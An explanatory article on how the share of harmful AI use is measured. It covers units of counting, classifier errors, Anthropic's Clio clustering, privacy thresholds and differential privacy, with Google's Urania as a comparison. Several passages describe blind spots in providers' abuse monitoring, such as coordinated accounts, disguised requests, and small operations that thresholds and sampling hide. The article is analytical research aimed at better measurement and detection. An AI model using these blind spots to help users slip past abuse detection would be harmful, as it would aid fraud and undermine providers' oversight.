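# Measuring what share of real AI use is harmful

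## What a share of harmful use is a share of

Anyone can use AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini over the internet. Most use is ordinary. About three quarters of conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans concern practical guidance, information or writing, according to OpenAI's 2025 study *How people are using ChatGPT*. But some people use these models to defraud others or break into computers, and some users are themselves harmed. The harmful share is the number of harmful uses divided by the number of all uses, both counted in the same stated unit over the same stated period.

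The harmful share depends on what someone decides to count in the numerator and the denominator. The same set of records can give a share of 0.2%, 5% or 20%, each arithmetically correct.

A small share can also be a large number of people or messages. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's products have more than one billion weekly active users. If one in 100,000 of them did something harmful in a given week, that would be more than 10,000 people. *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) gives a monthly count, which includes people who open the app only once a month. Adding the two figures would also count many people twice, since many use both companies' products. Counts of messages are scarcer and older. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (Newsio, 2025) cites OpenAI's figure of more than 3 billion messages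 a day in August 2025. If one in 10,000 of those messages was harmful, that would have been more than 300,000 a day.

### Who holds the conversations, and who reads them

ChatGPT and Claude run on computers that their providers operate or rent, so the provider has the text of each conversation at least briefly. Whether it keeps the text depends on its policies and contracts.

Providers store conversations partly to let users find old chats and partly to enforce usage rules. For business customers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days for text that passes through its programming interface, but up to two years for conversations that its automated systems flag as violations. Storage also lets a provider compare requests with one another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends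 hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. The whole series is plainly an attack, even though each variation may look like an isolated oddity. Similarly, a provider can recognize someone using a customer's stolen login details only by comparing the traffic with a record of what the customer normally does.

Some businesses have contracts for "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps nothing once it has answered. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models and required 30 days of storage. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models on those terms, and that Anthropic dropped the requirement in less than three months. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*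 describes the replacement, which lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems search the data for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose own staff handle them.

A company may hold all of its users' conversations but have too few staff to read them. At five seconds per message, a person working eight hours a day could read 5,760 messages, so reading 3 billion a day would take more than 500,000 people. Staff could read a random sample instead, but harmful use is so rare that they would read many conversations to find few harmful ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none.

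Privacy also limits who can read the conversations, because people tell these systems about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans. By default, Anthropic bars its employees from reading consumers' conversations unless the user agrees to share them as feedback or the employees are designated to enforce the usage policy. The company also keeps a record, which reviewers cannot alter, of every time a person accesses the business data that it stores for 30 days. OpenAI's researchers used automated tools to sort conversations for their 2025 study of ChatGPT and did not read any messages.

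### What outsiders get to see

The public has three kinds of evidence, and only aggregate analysis includes a count of all uses. In aggregate analysis, software sorts a large number of conversations and the AI company publishes totals. OpenAI's 2025 study covered 1.5 million conversations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) used a program that assigns each message to one of 53 categories. Anthropic's system Clio instead groups similar conversations without predefined categories.

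A threat intelligence report is a provider's published account of malicious operations that it found and stopped. These reports can describe in detail how a fraud gang or a state's hackers used a model. The cases they describe are part of the numerator of a harmful share, but the reports don't provide the denominator.

The remaining kind of measure counts abused accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, and its January edition gave 1.45 million for the previous six months. This eightfold rise in bans does not establish an eightfold rise in harmful use, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service and for signing up from a country it does not serve, and the total does not separate these bans from those for fraud or hacking. The share of accounts banned also can't be calculated, because the ban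 figure is not accompanied by a total number of accounts.

### What counts as harmful

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a polite but persuasive letter saying that an invoice is overdue and asking for payment by Friday. Freelancers often send such letters, and so do fraudsters, who send them to people who owe nothing.

A study could count a request in the numerator for at least six reasons. The request may be a policy violation, meaning it breaks the provider's own rules, whether or not anyone comes to harm. The user may intend to cheat or hurt someone. The model may refuse a request with a harmful purpose, or it may fulfil one. The exchange may harm the user, or it may lead to someone outside the conversation being harmed.

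These differ more often than one might expect. The table gives six invented histories that begin with the same words from the user. In all six, the provider's rules forbid both attempted and successful fraud.

| Who asks, and what follows | Policy violation | Malicious intent | Model writes the letter | Who comes to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A freelancer with a real invoice; the client pays | No | No | Yes | Nobody |
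| A freelancer in a country the provider does not serve; the client pays | Yes | No | Yes | Nobody |
| A freelancer; the model adds an unlawful late fee, and the client leaves | No | No | Yes | The user |
| A fraudster; the model refuses | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody |
| A fraudster; the recipient ignores the letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| A fraudster; the recipient pays | Yes | Yes | Yes | The recipient |

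If these six were the only uses, the harmful share would be 67% counting policy violations, 50% counting malicious intent, 33% counting only malicious requests that the model fulfilled, and 17% counting only uses that harmed the recipient. Nobody could work out any of these figures from the requests alone.

Most people care about the damage that harmful use causes, but a provider is badly placed to measure it. If someone uses a model to write a fraudulent letter, the payment goes through a bank, and the victim may complain to the police months later without ever learning that a model wrote the letter. Even if the fraud is proven, the fraudster might have written the letter just as well unaided. Policy violations are easier to count, since the provider wrote the rules and often has the text. The resulting figure is useful for judging how well a company enforces its rules, but it is a weak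 measure of damage, and it can change when the company rewrites a rule even if nobody behaves differently.

More context sometimes shows whether an ambiguous request is harmful. If the account that asked for the payment reminder also asked for 400 more, each in the name of a different company, the user is unlikely to be a freelancer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone looks at several interactions together. Signs that users are at risk of harming themselves or others can also be scattered across messages or buried in ordinary conversation, as OpenAI notes elsewhere.

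What counts as harmful can depend on whether one examines conversations or accounts. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to generate spam meant to raise websites in search results. No individual conversation broke the company's rules, but the coordinated pattern across the accounts did. Every account in the network was therefore in violation, and Anthropic removed them.

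### How software decides, and how it errs

Because people read so little of the text, providers rely on classifiers for most judgements. A classifier is a program that assigns text to a category, in this case harmful or harmless. Developers train some classifiers on examples that people have labelled. Others are large language models that follow written instructions. Many produce a score, and the provider chooses the score above which the system flags a conversation.

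A false positive is a harmless conversation that the classifier flags. Anthropic found that its classifiers sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own résumés, because résumés contain personal information. The classifiers also flagged programmers asking about network security and players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons discussing combat statistics. A false negative is a harmful conversation that the classifier misses. Anthropic's systems sometimes let forbidden content through when the user asked for a translation of it.

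If a provider lowers the score needed for a flag, its classifier will miss fewer harmful conversations but wrongly flag more harmless ones. When harmful conversations are rare, the wrong flags can outnumber the correct ones. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The share of conversations that a classifier flags is therefore not the harmful share, and calculating one from the other requires accounting for the classifier's error rates.

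Whether a flag is an error depends on the definition of harm. If a fraudster uses an AI to write a letter that the recipient ignores, flagging that conversation is correct if the aim is to count malicious intent, but a false positive if the aim is to count harm in the world. A claim that a classifier is 95% accurate therefore means little without the definition of harm used to measure it.

### What counts as one use

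The denominator depends on what the analyst counts as one use, which may be a message, a conversation, an account or an output. Suppose a small provider has 1,000 accounts, with 20,000 conversations and 100,000 messages in total. Two of the accounts belong to abusers and contain 1,000 of the conversations and 20,000 of the messages. For simplicity, everything the abusers do counts as harmful.

| Unit of counting | All uses | Harmful uses | Harmful share |
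|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Conversations | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Messages | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% |

The share rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom because the abusers are heavy users. An average account on this service sends 100 messages, and an average abusive account sends 10,000. The share of messages divided by the share of accounts always equals the ratio of these two averages. A provider could report the 0.2% to look safe, and a critic could report the 20%.

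The harmful shares of accounts, messages and outputs measure different things, so none of them is the true figure. The share of accounts comes closest to measuring how many people abuse the service, although one person can open several accounts. The share of messages measures how much of the model's work goes to abusers. For mass spam, outputs may be the best unit, since a user can request 500 letters in a single message.

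The share of users can also be larger than the share of messages. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The share of users is seven times the share of messages because these users send a few such messages among many ordinary ones. The estimates count signs of distress but do not show that ChatGPT caused it, and some of the conversations may have helped. OpenAI's figures for suicide, 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because they use different definitions. The user figure counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

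The period also matters, especially for shares of users. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in any given week, the share over a year could be near 0.07%, assuming they are the same people every week, or about 3.6%, assuming they are different people each week and the body of users stays the same.

Finally, the share depends on whose use is counted in the denominator. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) leaves out the company's programming tool Codex and its products for businesses and schools. In its June 2026 data on how people's use deepens over time, OpenAI left out users under 18 and users it had banned. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of ordinary adoption, but in a study of harm it would remove much of the use the study is meant to measure. If the small provider banned its two abusers and then dropped banned accounts from its records,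 its harmful share would be zero in all three units.

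## How conversations are grouped without people reading them

An analyst who sorts conversations into a fixed list of categories will find only the uses on the list. Anthropic designed Clio to find the others. The software groups similar conversations into clusters and gives each cluster a title, so an analyst who never thought to look for dream interpretation can learn that many people ask Claude for it. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The company still refers researchers to its 2024 paper for the details, although it has probably replaced some of the tool's models since then.

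### From a conversation to a cluster

Suppose Lucía, a freelance illustrator, tells Claude in Spanish that the Hartwell Gallery has owed her €640 since March. She asks for a polite letter requesting payment by Friday, then a firmer version, and finally a dinner idea.

Clio starts with a random sample, which Anthropic has drawn in two ways. The first picks conversations at random, so Lucía's has the same chance as any other. The second picks individual model replies at random and keeps one per conversation, which favors long conversations. The choice of method can greatly change the measured share of harmful conversations. If 990 harmless conversations have 2 replies each and 10 harmful ones have 20 each, the harmful ones are 1% of conversations but contain 200 of the 2,180 replies, so they would make up about 9% of a small sample drawn by reply. Sampling by reply also cuts the transcript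 off at the chosen reply, so Clio misses anything harmful that comes later. Anthropic sampled one million conversations directly for its survey of general use.

The next step is to extract facets from each conversation, which are attributes such as the language or the task the user wants done. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of messages. For the rest, Anthropic used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, to answer a fixed question about every conversation, such as what the user's overall request is. Its instructions were to answer in at most two English sentences, to leave out names and other identifying details, and to assume neither good nor bad faith.

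The model might summarize Lucía's conversation as "write a firm letter asking a client to pay an overdue invoice". The summary would leave out the gallery's name and probably the dinner too. When Anthropic's staff checked summaries by hand, the main fault they found was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests, though the model tended to keep any harmful ones.

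Clio next looks for other summaries with a similar meaning. It can't do this just by comparing words, because "chase a customer for an unpaid bill" shares hardly any words with Lucía's summary. Instead, it uses an embedding model to convert each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like map coordinates. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, as nearby places on a map do. The unpaid bill would be near Lucía's invoice, and a request for a sonnet about the sea would be far from both. A map needs only two numbers for each place, but Clio's embedding model uses 768 for each summary. Its developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of texts.

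Clio then divides the summaries into clusters with a method called k-means, where k is the number of clusters the analyst asks for. The example below uses four summaries with two coordinates each, and k = 2.

| Summary | Coordinates | Cluster in round 1 | Cluster in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a client to pay an invoice | (1, 1) | A | A |
| Remind a tenant about late rent | (2, 1) | B | A |
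| Fix a database error | (8, 8) | B | B |
| Find the bug in a web page | (9, 8) | B | B |

The algorithm needs a starting center for each cluster. Here, by bad luck, it starts with A's center on the invoice and B's center on the rent reminder. Each summary joins the cluster with the nearest center, so both programming requests join B. Each center then moves to the average position of its cluster's members, which takes B's center to about (6.3, 5.7). In round 2, the rent reminder is closer to A's center, so it switches to A. The centers move again, no summary changes cluster, and the algorithm stops.

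Real conversations rarely form such separate clumps. Anthropic describes them as a continuum, which k-means cuts into neighborhoods, so the boundaries are partly arbitrary. In practice k can be in the thousands. Anthropic does not publish the exact values, because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would form its own cluster.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes a two-sentence description of each cluster and a title of at most ten words. It is given 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the title describes the conversations in the cluster but not those nearby. Lucía's cluster might get the title "Write payment reminders and debt collection letters". In research use, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet removes any whose title or description could identify someone.

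Thousands of titles are still too many to read, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the titles and descriptions and uses k-means to sort them into neighborhoods of about 40 clusters. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood and merges duplicates across neighborhoods. It then assigns every cluster to one of these parent categories and renames each parent to fit the clusters assigned to it. The process repeats, reducing the number of clusters by the same factor each time, until the top level is short enough. For example, 1,000 clusters might become 100 and then 10. Lucía's letter might now be under "Draft business correspondence", within "Assist with business operations".

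Titles near the top can be very vague. Anthropic ran Clio on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one conversation, a person asked why their crew in a Roblox game wanted to play ranked matches against the best crews. The lowest-level title, about competitive gaming strategies and rankings, described this well, but the top-level title was "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment". A small cluster of harmful requests could go unnoticed under a title like that unless an analyst opened the lower levels.

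The analyst can browse the clusters as a tree or as a map with similar clusters near each other. They can color the map by another facet, for example to show where Spanish is common or where the model often refuses. An analyst doing research cannot open Lucía's conversation, which is now one of those counted under a cluster's title.

Anthropic estimated that running this process on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for extracting the facets. A person who spent one minute reading each conversation would need about 1,670 hours.

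### How accurate the grouping is

Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics it knew, because nobody knows the true distribution of topics in real use. Staff chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and Claude invented narrower topics within them and wrote 19,476 transcripts in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the transcripts without access to the categories. Claude then assigned each finished cluster to one of the 20 categories. This put 94% of the transcripts in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was similar across languages, from about 93% in Georgian to 95% in English.

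A second set of 19,488 transcripts covered 18 kinds of inappropriate or unethical request, including illegal drug manufacture and academic cheating. Accuracy on these was 84%, down from 94% on the first set. Anthropic attributes some of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the artificial transcripts worse, and some to overlap between categories. For instance, a conversation that promotes a quack cure might belong under either pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

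Staff also checked each stage separately on real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety systems. The table shows these results alongside those for the artificial transcripts.

| What Anthropic checked | Ordinary conversations | Concerning conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summary matches the conversation | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster title matches its contents | 99% | 96% |
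| Higher-level title matches its contents | 95% | 99% |
| Artificial transcript ends in the right category | 94% | 84% |

These results are good for a survey of what people commonly do with Claude, but even the 84% figure doesn't establish that Clio handles rare harms well.

One reason is that 94% accuracy on 100,000 conversations leaves room for 6,000 errors. If 100 of the conversations concern fraud, Clio could misplace every one of them and still score 94%. If it placed those 100 correctly but also put 0.1% of the other 99,900 in the fraud category, the category would appear about twice its true size. The test did not show how Clio handles categories this small, because its harmful categories were large. Academic cheating alone had 763 transcripts, about 4% of the concerning set.

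The clustering method also tends to serve small groups badly. K-means tries to keep the members of each cluster close to their center. With two clusters, as He (2024) explains in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, this amounts to maximizing

size of cluster 1 × size of cluster 2 × (distance between their centers)².

The product of the two groups' sizes is largest when the sizes are equal. For 1,000 conversations, an even split gives 500 × 500 = 250,000, and a split of 990 and 10 gives 9,900. The uneven split scores better only if its centers are at least about five times as far apart as those of the even split. K-means may therefore cut a large group in half and leave a small one mixed in with part of it.

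Asking for more clusters helps separate small groups from large ones. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) gives an example with one large group and two small ones. K-means with three clusters assigned part of the large group to the small ones. With six clusters, it found both small groups correctly and split the large one into four. Clio's thousands of clusters should help in the same way, but only for groups big enough to get their own cluster. Anthropic's cost estimate assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster, so five conversations about an unusual poison would probably end up in a bigger cluster about chemistry or medicine, with a title that describes most of the conversations in it.

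Claude wrote the test conversations to fit their topics, but someone who wants help with a crime has reason to disguise the request. The test conversations therefore provide little evidence of how well Clio handles disguised requests.

### Concern scores

For enforcement, Anthropic runs a separate version of Clio that keeps the small clusters. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that a few authorized staff can trace this version's results back to individual accounts.

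Anthropic has used Clio to check the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each of 500,000 randomly sampled conversations a concern score from 1 to 5. A friendly chat about favorite books should score 1, a heated but civil argument about politics 2, and an explicit threat of violence 5. Each cluster then had an average concern score and a flag rate, the fraction of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

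Across clusters, the correlation between the two measures was 0.71, where 1 would mean they rose together in a perfect straight line. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so one measure accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other. Staff can look for errors in the clusters where the two disagree.

Clusters with a high flag rate but a low concern score are likely to contain false positives. Anthropic used this mismatch to find the wrongly flagged résumés, security-related programming questions and Dungeons & Dragons statistics. The résumés may have set off classifiers meant to catch people who track or target others. Another harmless cluster was about choosing profile pictures and headshots.

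The opposite pattern points to false negatives, such as the missed translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The user did not necessarily get what they wanted in a missed conversation, since the model may have refused.

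All these findings depend on the concern score, which is a model's judgment that Anthropic treated as the ground truth for this analysis. If the scoring model and the classifiers both miss the same kind of harm, clusters containing it will have low scores and low flag rates, and the comparison will not reveal the mistake.

Anthropic compared the model's scores with human scores on the same 200 conversations it had used to check the summaries. The rank correlation was 0.84, so people and the model put the conversations in a similar order. But half of the 200 had already been flagged as potentially harmful, and ranking a mixture of plainly harmless and possibly harmful conversations is easier than picking out the few bad ones in ordinary traffic. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the model's scores are higher or lower than people's overall. If people gave four conversations 1, 2,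 3 and 4 and the model gave them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation would be a perfect 1, but counting scores of 4 and above as harmful would give one harmful conversation from the human scores and two from the model's.

Averaging scores over a cluster can also hide a few serious cases among many harmless ones. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 conversations, of which 990 score 1 and 10 score 5. Its average is 1.04, well below that of a cluster full of civil political arguments. Anthropic's published chart omits clusters averaging under 1.75 for readability, so this one would not appear. The comparison works best for harms that make up much of a cluster.

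### Abuse that shows only across accounts

In September 2024, Anthropic noticed a large cluster of conversations in which many different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. This exposed an automated spam network, which Anthropic removed. Any one of the requests could have come from a shop owner who wanted more visitors, so a classifier that examined one conversation at a time could have worked perfectly and still flagged none of them.

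Anthropic found two related cases using Clio. In one, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke a rule, and although Anthropic does not usually remove an account for a single violation of that kind, it removed these accounts because they were acting together. In the other case, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude without permission.

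Clio groups requests by meaning, so it can find similar requests that a search for matching text would miss. Such a search would have missed the formats that several of these operations used. But a cluster of similar requests is only a lead, since a school assignment can also prompt hundreds of people to ask nearly the same question. Designated staff therefore read conversations from a suspicious cluster before they act, and Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on clusters.

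Clio looks across accounts, so it is suited to detecting a group that spreads a harmful project over many of them. Anthropic also uses a method called hierarchical summarization to examine one user's interactions in depth and flag possible harms. This method is better suited to cases where one person splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests.

Staff can also use Clio to examine a subject that worries them. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations related to American politics and then clustered only those. Some clusters were plainly benign, such as explanations of the political system. Others led to further Clio runs, limited reading by staff and, in some cases, the removal of accounts. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

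### Discovering a pattern and counting a category

In the spam case, Clio identified activity worth knowing about. Measuring the harmful share instead requires counting how many conversations belong to a category, so someone has to define the category first and apply the same definition to every conversation.

A cluster can include conversations that don't fit its title and miss others that do, so its size is not a reliable count. Suppose a run on 100,000 conversations produces a cluster of 400 titled "Write deceptive debt collection letters". A newspaper might report that 0.4% of conversations involve this fraud. But perhaps only 120 of the 400 are fraudulent, and the rest come from people like Lucía. Perhaps another 90 fraudulent letters are in a cluster about professional emails. The true share would then be 0.21%, which nobody could learn from the cluster's title and size.

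Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that clusters cannot support strong claims about how common different harms are. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in how the model words its summaries can split one topic among several clusters. Each conversation is also assigned to only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude's consumer service cover more than one topic. A single harmful request in a long conversation about something else may therefore not appear in the results.

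The titles also tend to exaggerate. Anthropic instructs the model to slightly prefer titles that clearly describe harmful behavior. This makes sense for staff looking for abuse, who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real case, but it misleads anyone who reads the titles as a survey. Anthropic gives the example of ordinary legal guidance being titled "uncredentialed legal advice".

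The question an analyst gives the model can distort the results even more. If the analyst asks what went wrong in each conversation and offers no option for "nothing", the model will name a fault every time, and the clusters will make it look as if every conversation had a problem. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch, because no one can read the conversations behind the results. The published accuracy figure doesn't cover questions like this, because Anthropic measured it on the topics of conversations. Anthropic says the figure should not be cited for clusters about a model's behavior or a user's emotions.

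Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories for counting. An analyst can do this with Anthropic's own tool by asking a multiple-choice question about every conversation and tallying the answers. For example, the question could be whether the user appears to be requesting payment for a debt that does not exist, with "yes", "no" and "unclear" as the choices. The tally would still contain errors, but because they would all concern one stated category, an analyst could measure them and try to correct them. Clusters can then show what kinds of conversation fall under "yes". Analysts can also use clusters beforehand to find new kinds of abuse, which they must notice before they can write questions about them.

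### What clustering leaves out

Anthropic acknowledges that Clio cannot determine what a user intends. If a fraudster asks for the same letter as Lucía, but about an invented debt, the two conversations will have the same summary and join the same cluster. Someone could also divide a harmful project among several companies' models, so that no single company has enough of it to recognize the harm. Clio also analyzes only conversations, so it cannot show whether anyone sent the letter or paid.

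Clio also needs many similar conversations to form a cluster. Anthropic says this makes it unsuitable for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse, however serious the consequences. Better models might reduce the errors in summaries and titles, but they would not remove this limitation.

If the software finds no sign of a harm, the harm may still be present. The software may have misread the relevant conversations, or users may have disguised them. If the misuse is rare, even a large random sample may not include any of it.

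## What privacy protection costs the measurement

The privacy protections in the research version of Clio can remove evidence of harm along with identifying details.

### Leaving out personal details

Anthropic's instruction to leave identifying details out of the summaries covers all proper nouns, including the names of organizations. Suppose that in 300 sampled conversations, users ask for emails urging customers of one small bank to check a recent payment. If the summaries kept the bank's name, an analyst might notice that someone was targeting it, but without the name these look like ordinary requests for customer service emails, and many such requests do come from real banks. Requests from 40 accounts for a cruel poem about the same teacher would seem to come from 40 unrelated people, each with a grudge. Anthropic acknowledges that its privacy measures may hide important clusters, including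 some about public figures or organizations.

This protection interferes less with counting. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about a conversation, it still reads the whole text, including names, but outputs only the answer. The bank's name can therefore help the model recognize a fraud without appearing in anything an analyst sees.

### Dropping small clusters

An aggregation threshold is the minimum number of accounts or conversations that a cluster needs before analysts may see it. Clio applies both minimums, since 500 conversations on one subject might all come from one person. But some abuse also consists of a few accounts producing a lot of text, so the account minimum can hide it from analysts.

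An operation might run 2,000 conversations from 20 accounts in a month when the provider handles one billion. A random sample of one million would include 1 in 1,000 conversations, so it would contain two of the operation's on average, and about one sample in seven would contain none. A threshold of 50 conversations would then exclude the operation from the results, but sampling would already have left out nearly all of its conversations.

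A bigger sample helps only if the threshold is a number of conversations. The table assumes that all the operation's sampled conversations fall into one cluster. Its cost figures are based on Anthropic's 2024 estimate for running Clio.

| Conversations sampled | Expected number from the operation | Reaches 50 conversations? | Reaches 50 accounts? | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | No | No | $490 |
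| 25 million | 50 | About half the time | No | $12,200 |
| 1 billion | 2,000 | Yes | No | $488,000 |

A large provider could afford any of these runs. But the operation has only 20 accounts, so a minimum of 50 accounts would hide it even if the provider analyzed every conversation.

Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, tested the effect of a minimum cluster size on 3,000 artificial conversations, many containing planted strings such as made-up email addresses. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster cut the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32. The dropped clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings, which suggests that they held few of the conversations. This is a small loss for a survey of common uses, but a rare harm is likely to be in one of the dropped clusters.

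Anthropic now merges some small clusters instead of removing them, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities. With fixed categories, a reader can sometimes recover a hidden count by subtraction. If a cluster has 100 conversations, and the published figures are 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining conversation must have been "high". Anthropic does not consider this a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or group.

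### Auditing the summaries

The model that checks Clio's clusters for identifying details scores each title and description from 1 (the text could identify an individual) to 5 (it could identify nobody). A score of 3 means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2.

Anthropic counts information about a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees as private. A cluster about flooding one recognizable bakery with fake reviews should therefore fail the privacy audit, though a cluster about fake reviews in general would pass. This makes the published clusters a poor guide to abuse aimed at small, specific targets.

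Human reviewers may remove more material. Before sharing results with outside researchers in 2026, Anthropic's staff read every cluster title and description. Anthropic reports that they shared most of the clusters describing misuse but withheld text about how users had got around its safeguards. Across three studies, the clusters that staff redacted or removed for any reason accounted for about 3% to 4% of conversations. If less than 1% of conversations are harmful, the withheld material could be several times larger than the share an outsider is trying to measure.

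### What enforcement staff can see

The enforcement version of Clio, which keeps small clusters and links results to accounts, also skips the audit. The operation with 20 accounts averages 100 conversations per account, so if one sampled conversation looks suspicious, staff can follow the link to its account and find about 99 more. They can also start with a narrower set of conversations, as they did before the 2024 US elections, so that a small operation makes up a larger share of what they examine.

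Anthropic could therefore ban the operation and, in the same month, publish clusters that contain no sign of it. Both results would be correct, but an outsider could not use the clusters to check how much abuse the enforcement staff had found or whether they had missed any.

### Adding noise to the counts

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical limit on what the published results can reveal about any one conversation. A method is differentially private if, for any possible set of results,

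probability with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ,

and the same holds with "with" and "without" swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, which can be zero. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including your conversation can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. With ε = 5, it could make a result 148 times as likely.

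To publish a count under this rule, a program adds random noise to it. One conversation can change a count by at most 1, so the program can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which is symmetrical and has a sharp peak at zero. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4/ε, and about 95% of draws fall within 3/ε of zero. For ε = 0.1, that range is −30 to 30.

The noise has the same scale whether the true count is large or small. Here is its effect on three counts from a sample of one million conversations, with ε = 0.1.

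| True count in a fixed category | Usual range after noise | Usual range as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,970 to 2,030 | 0.197% to 0.203% |
| 50 | 20 to 80 | 0.002% to 0.008% |
| 2 | −28 to 32 | Too uncertain to use |

The noise usually changes the count of 2,000 by about 30, which is a small error. Chance variation in which conversations enter the sample would move the count by more, up to about 88 in either direction. But the privacy budget, ε, has to cover every question. If an analyst asks 20 questions and divides the same ε equally among them, the noise on each answer becomes 20 times as large, and the usual error grows from 30 to 600.

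A cluster that isn't known in advance is harder to protect, because its existence and its title both come from the conversations. If only one person has ever asked about a certain poison, a title naming the poison would reveal that somebody asked. In a differentially private system, the set of clusters and their titles must therefore not depend on any single conversation.

### Google's Urania

Google researchers built *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which begins much as Clio does but uses a differentially private version of k-means that produces noisy cluster centers. Urania also adds noise to the size of every cluster and skips those whose noisy size falls below a threshold.

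To title a cluster of conversations, Urania takes a sample of them and has a model pick up to five keywords for each from a list of about 200. It then counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the title. That model isn't given the conversations or their summaries, so it can't repeat a name from them, but it also can't identify a harm that the keywords don't describe.

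The researchers tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those from a simplified version of Clio. The ε values below are totals for the whole process.

| Total ε | Share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania captured |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strictest. The first tightening, from 17 to 14, removed 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell from their tests which ones. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for harm, because a missing topic might be harmful.

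The titles lose detail too. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Yet a model asked to choose between the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that human judges might notice the lost detail more easily.

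Google has since used Urania on 2.1 million real Gemini conversations about making and editing images, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports about 800 clusters, excluding any with fewer than 50 conversations, and the answers to 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wanted to change the lighting. The noise was too great to compare some measures precisely, such as how many adjectives people used, but the yes-or-no questions still gave usable percentages, even for single countries. A question about fraud could work the same way if enough of the answers were "yes".

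The total ε for the study was at most 0.04, far stricter than any setting in the 2025 tests. Random sampling helps make this possible because any given conversation is probably not in the sample. For example, if each conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected, and nobody outside can tell which ones were, an analysis with an ε of 3.7 on the sample has an ε of just under 0.04 for the full set. Sampling also hides the small operation, because each of its conversations is probably left out too.

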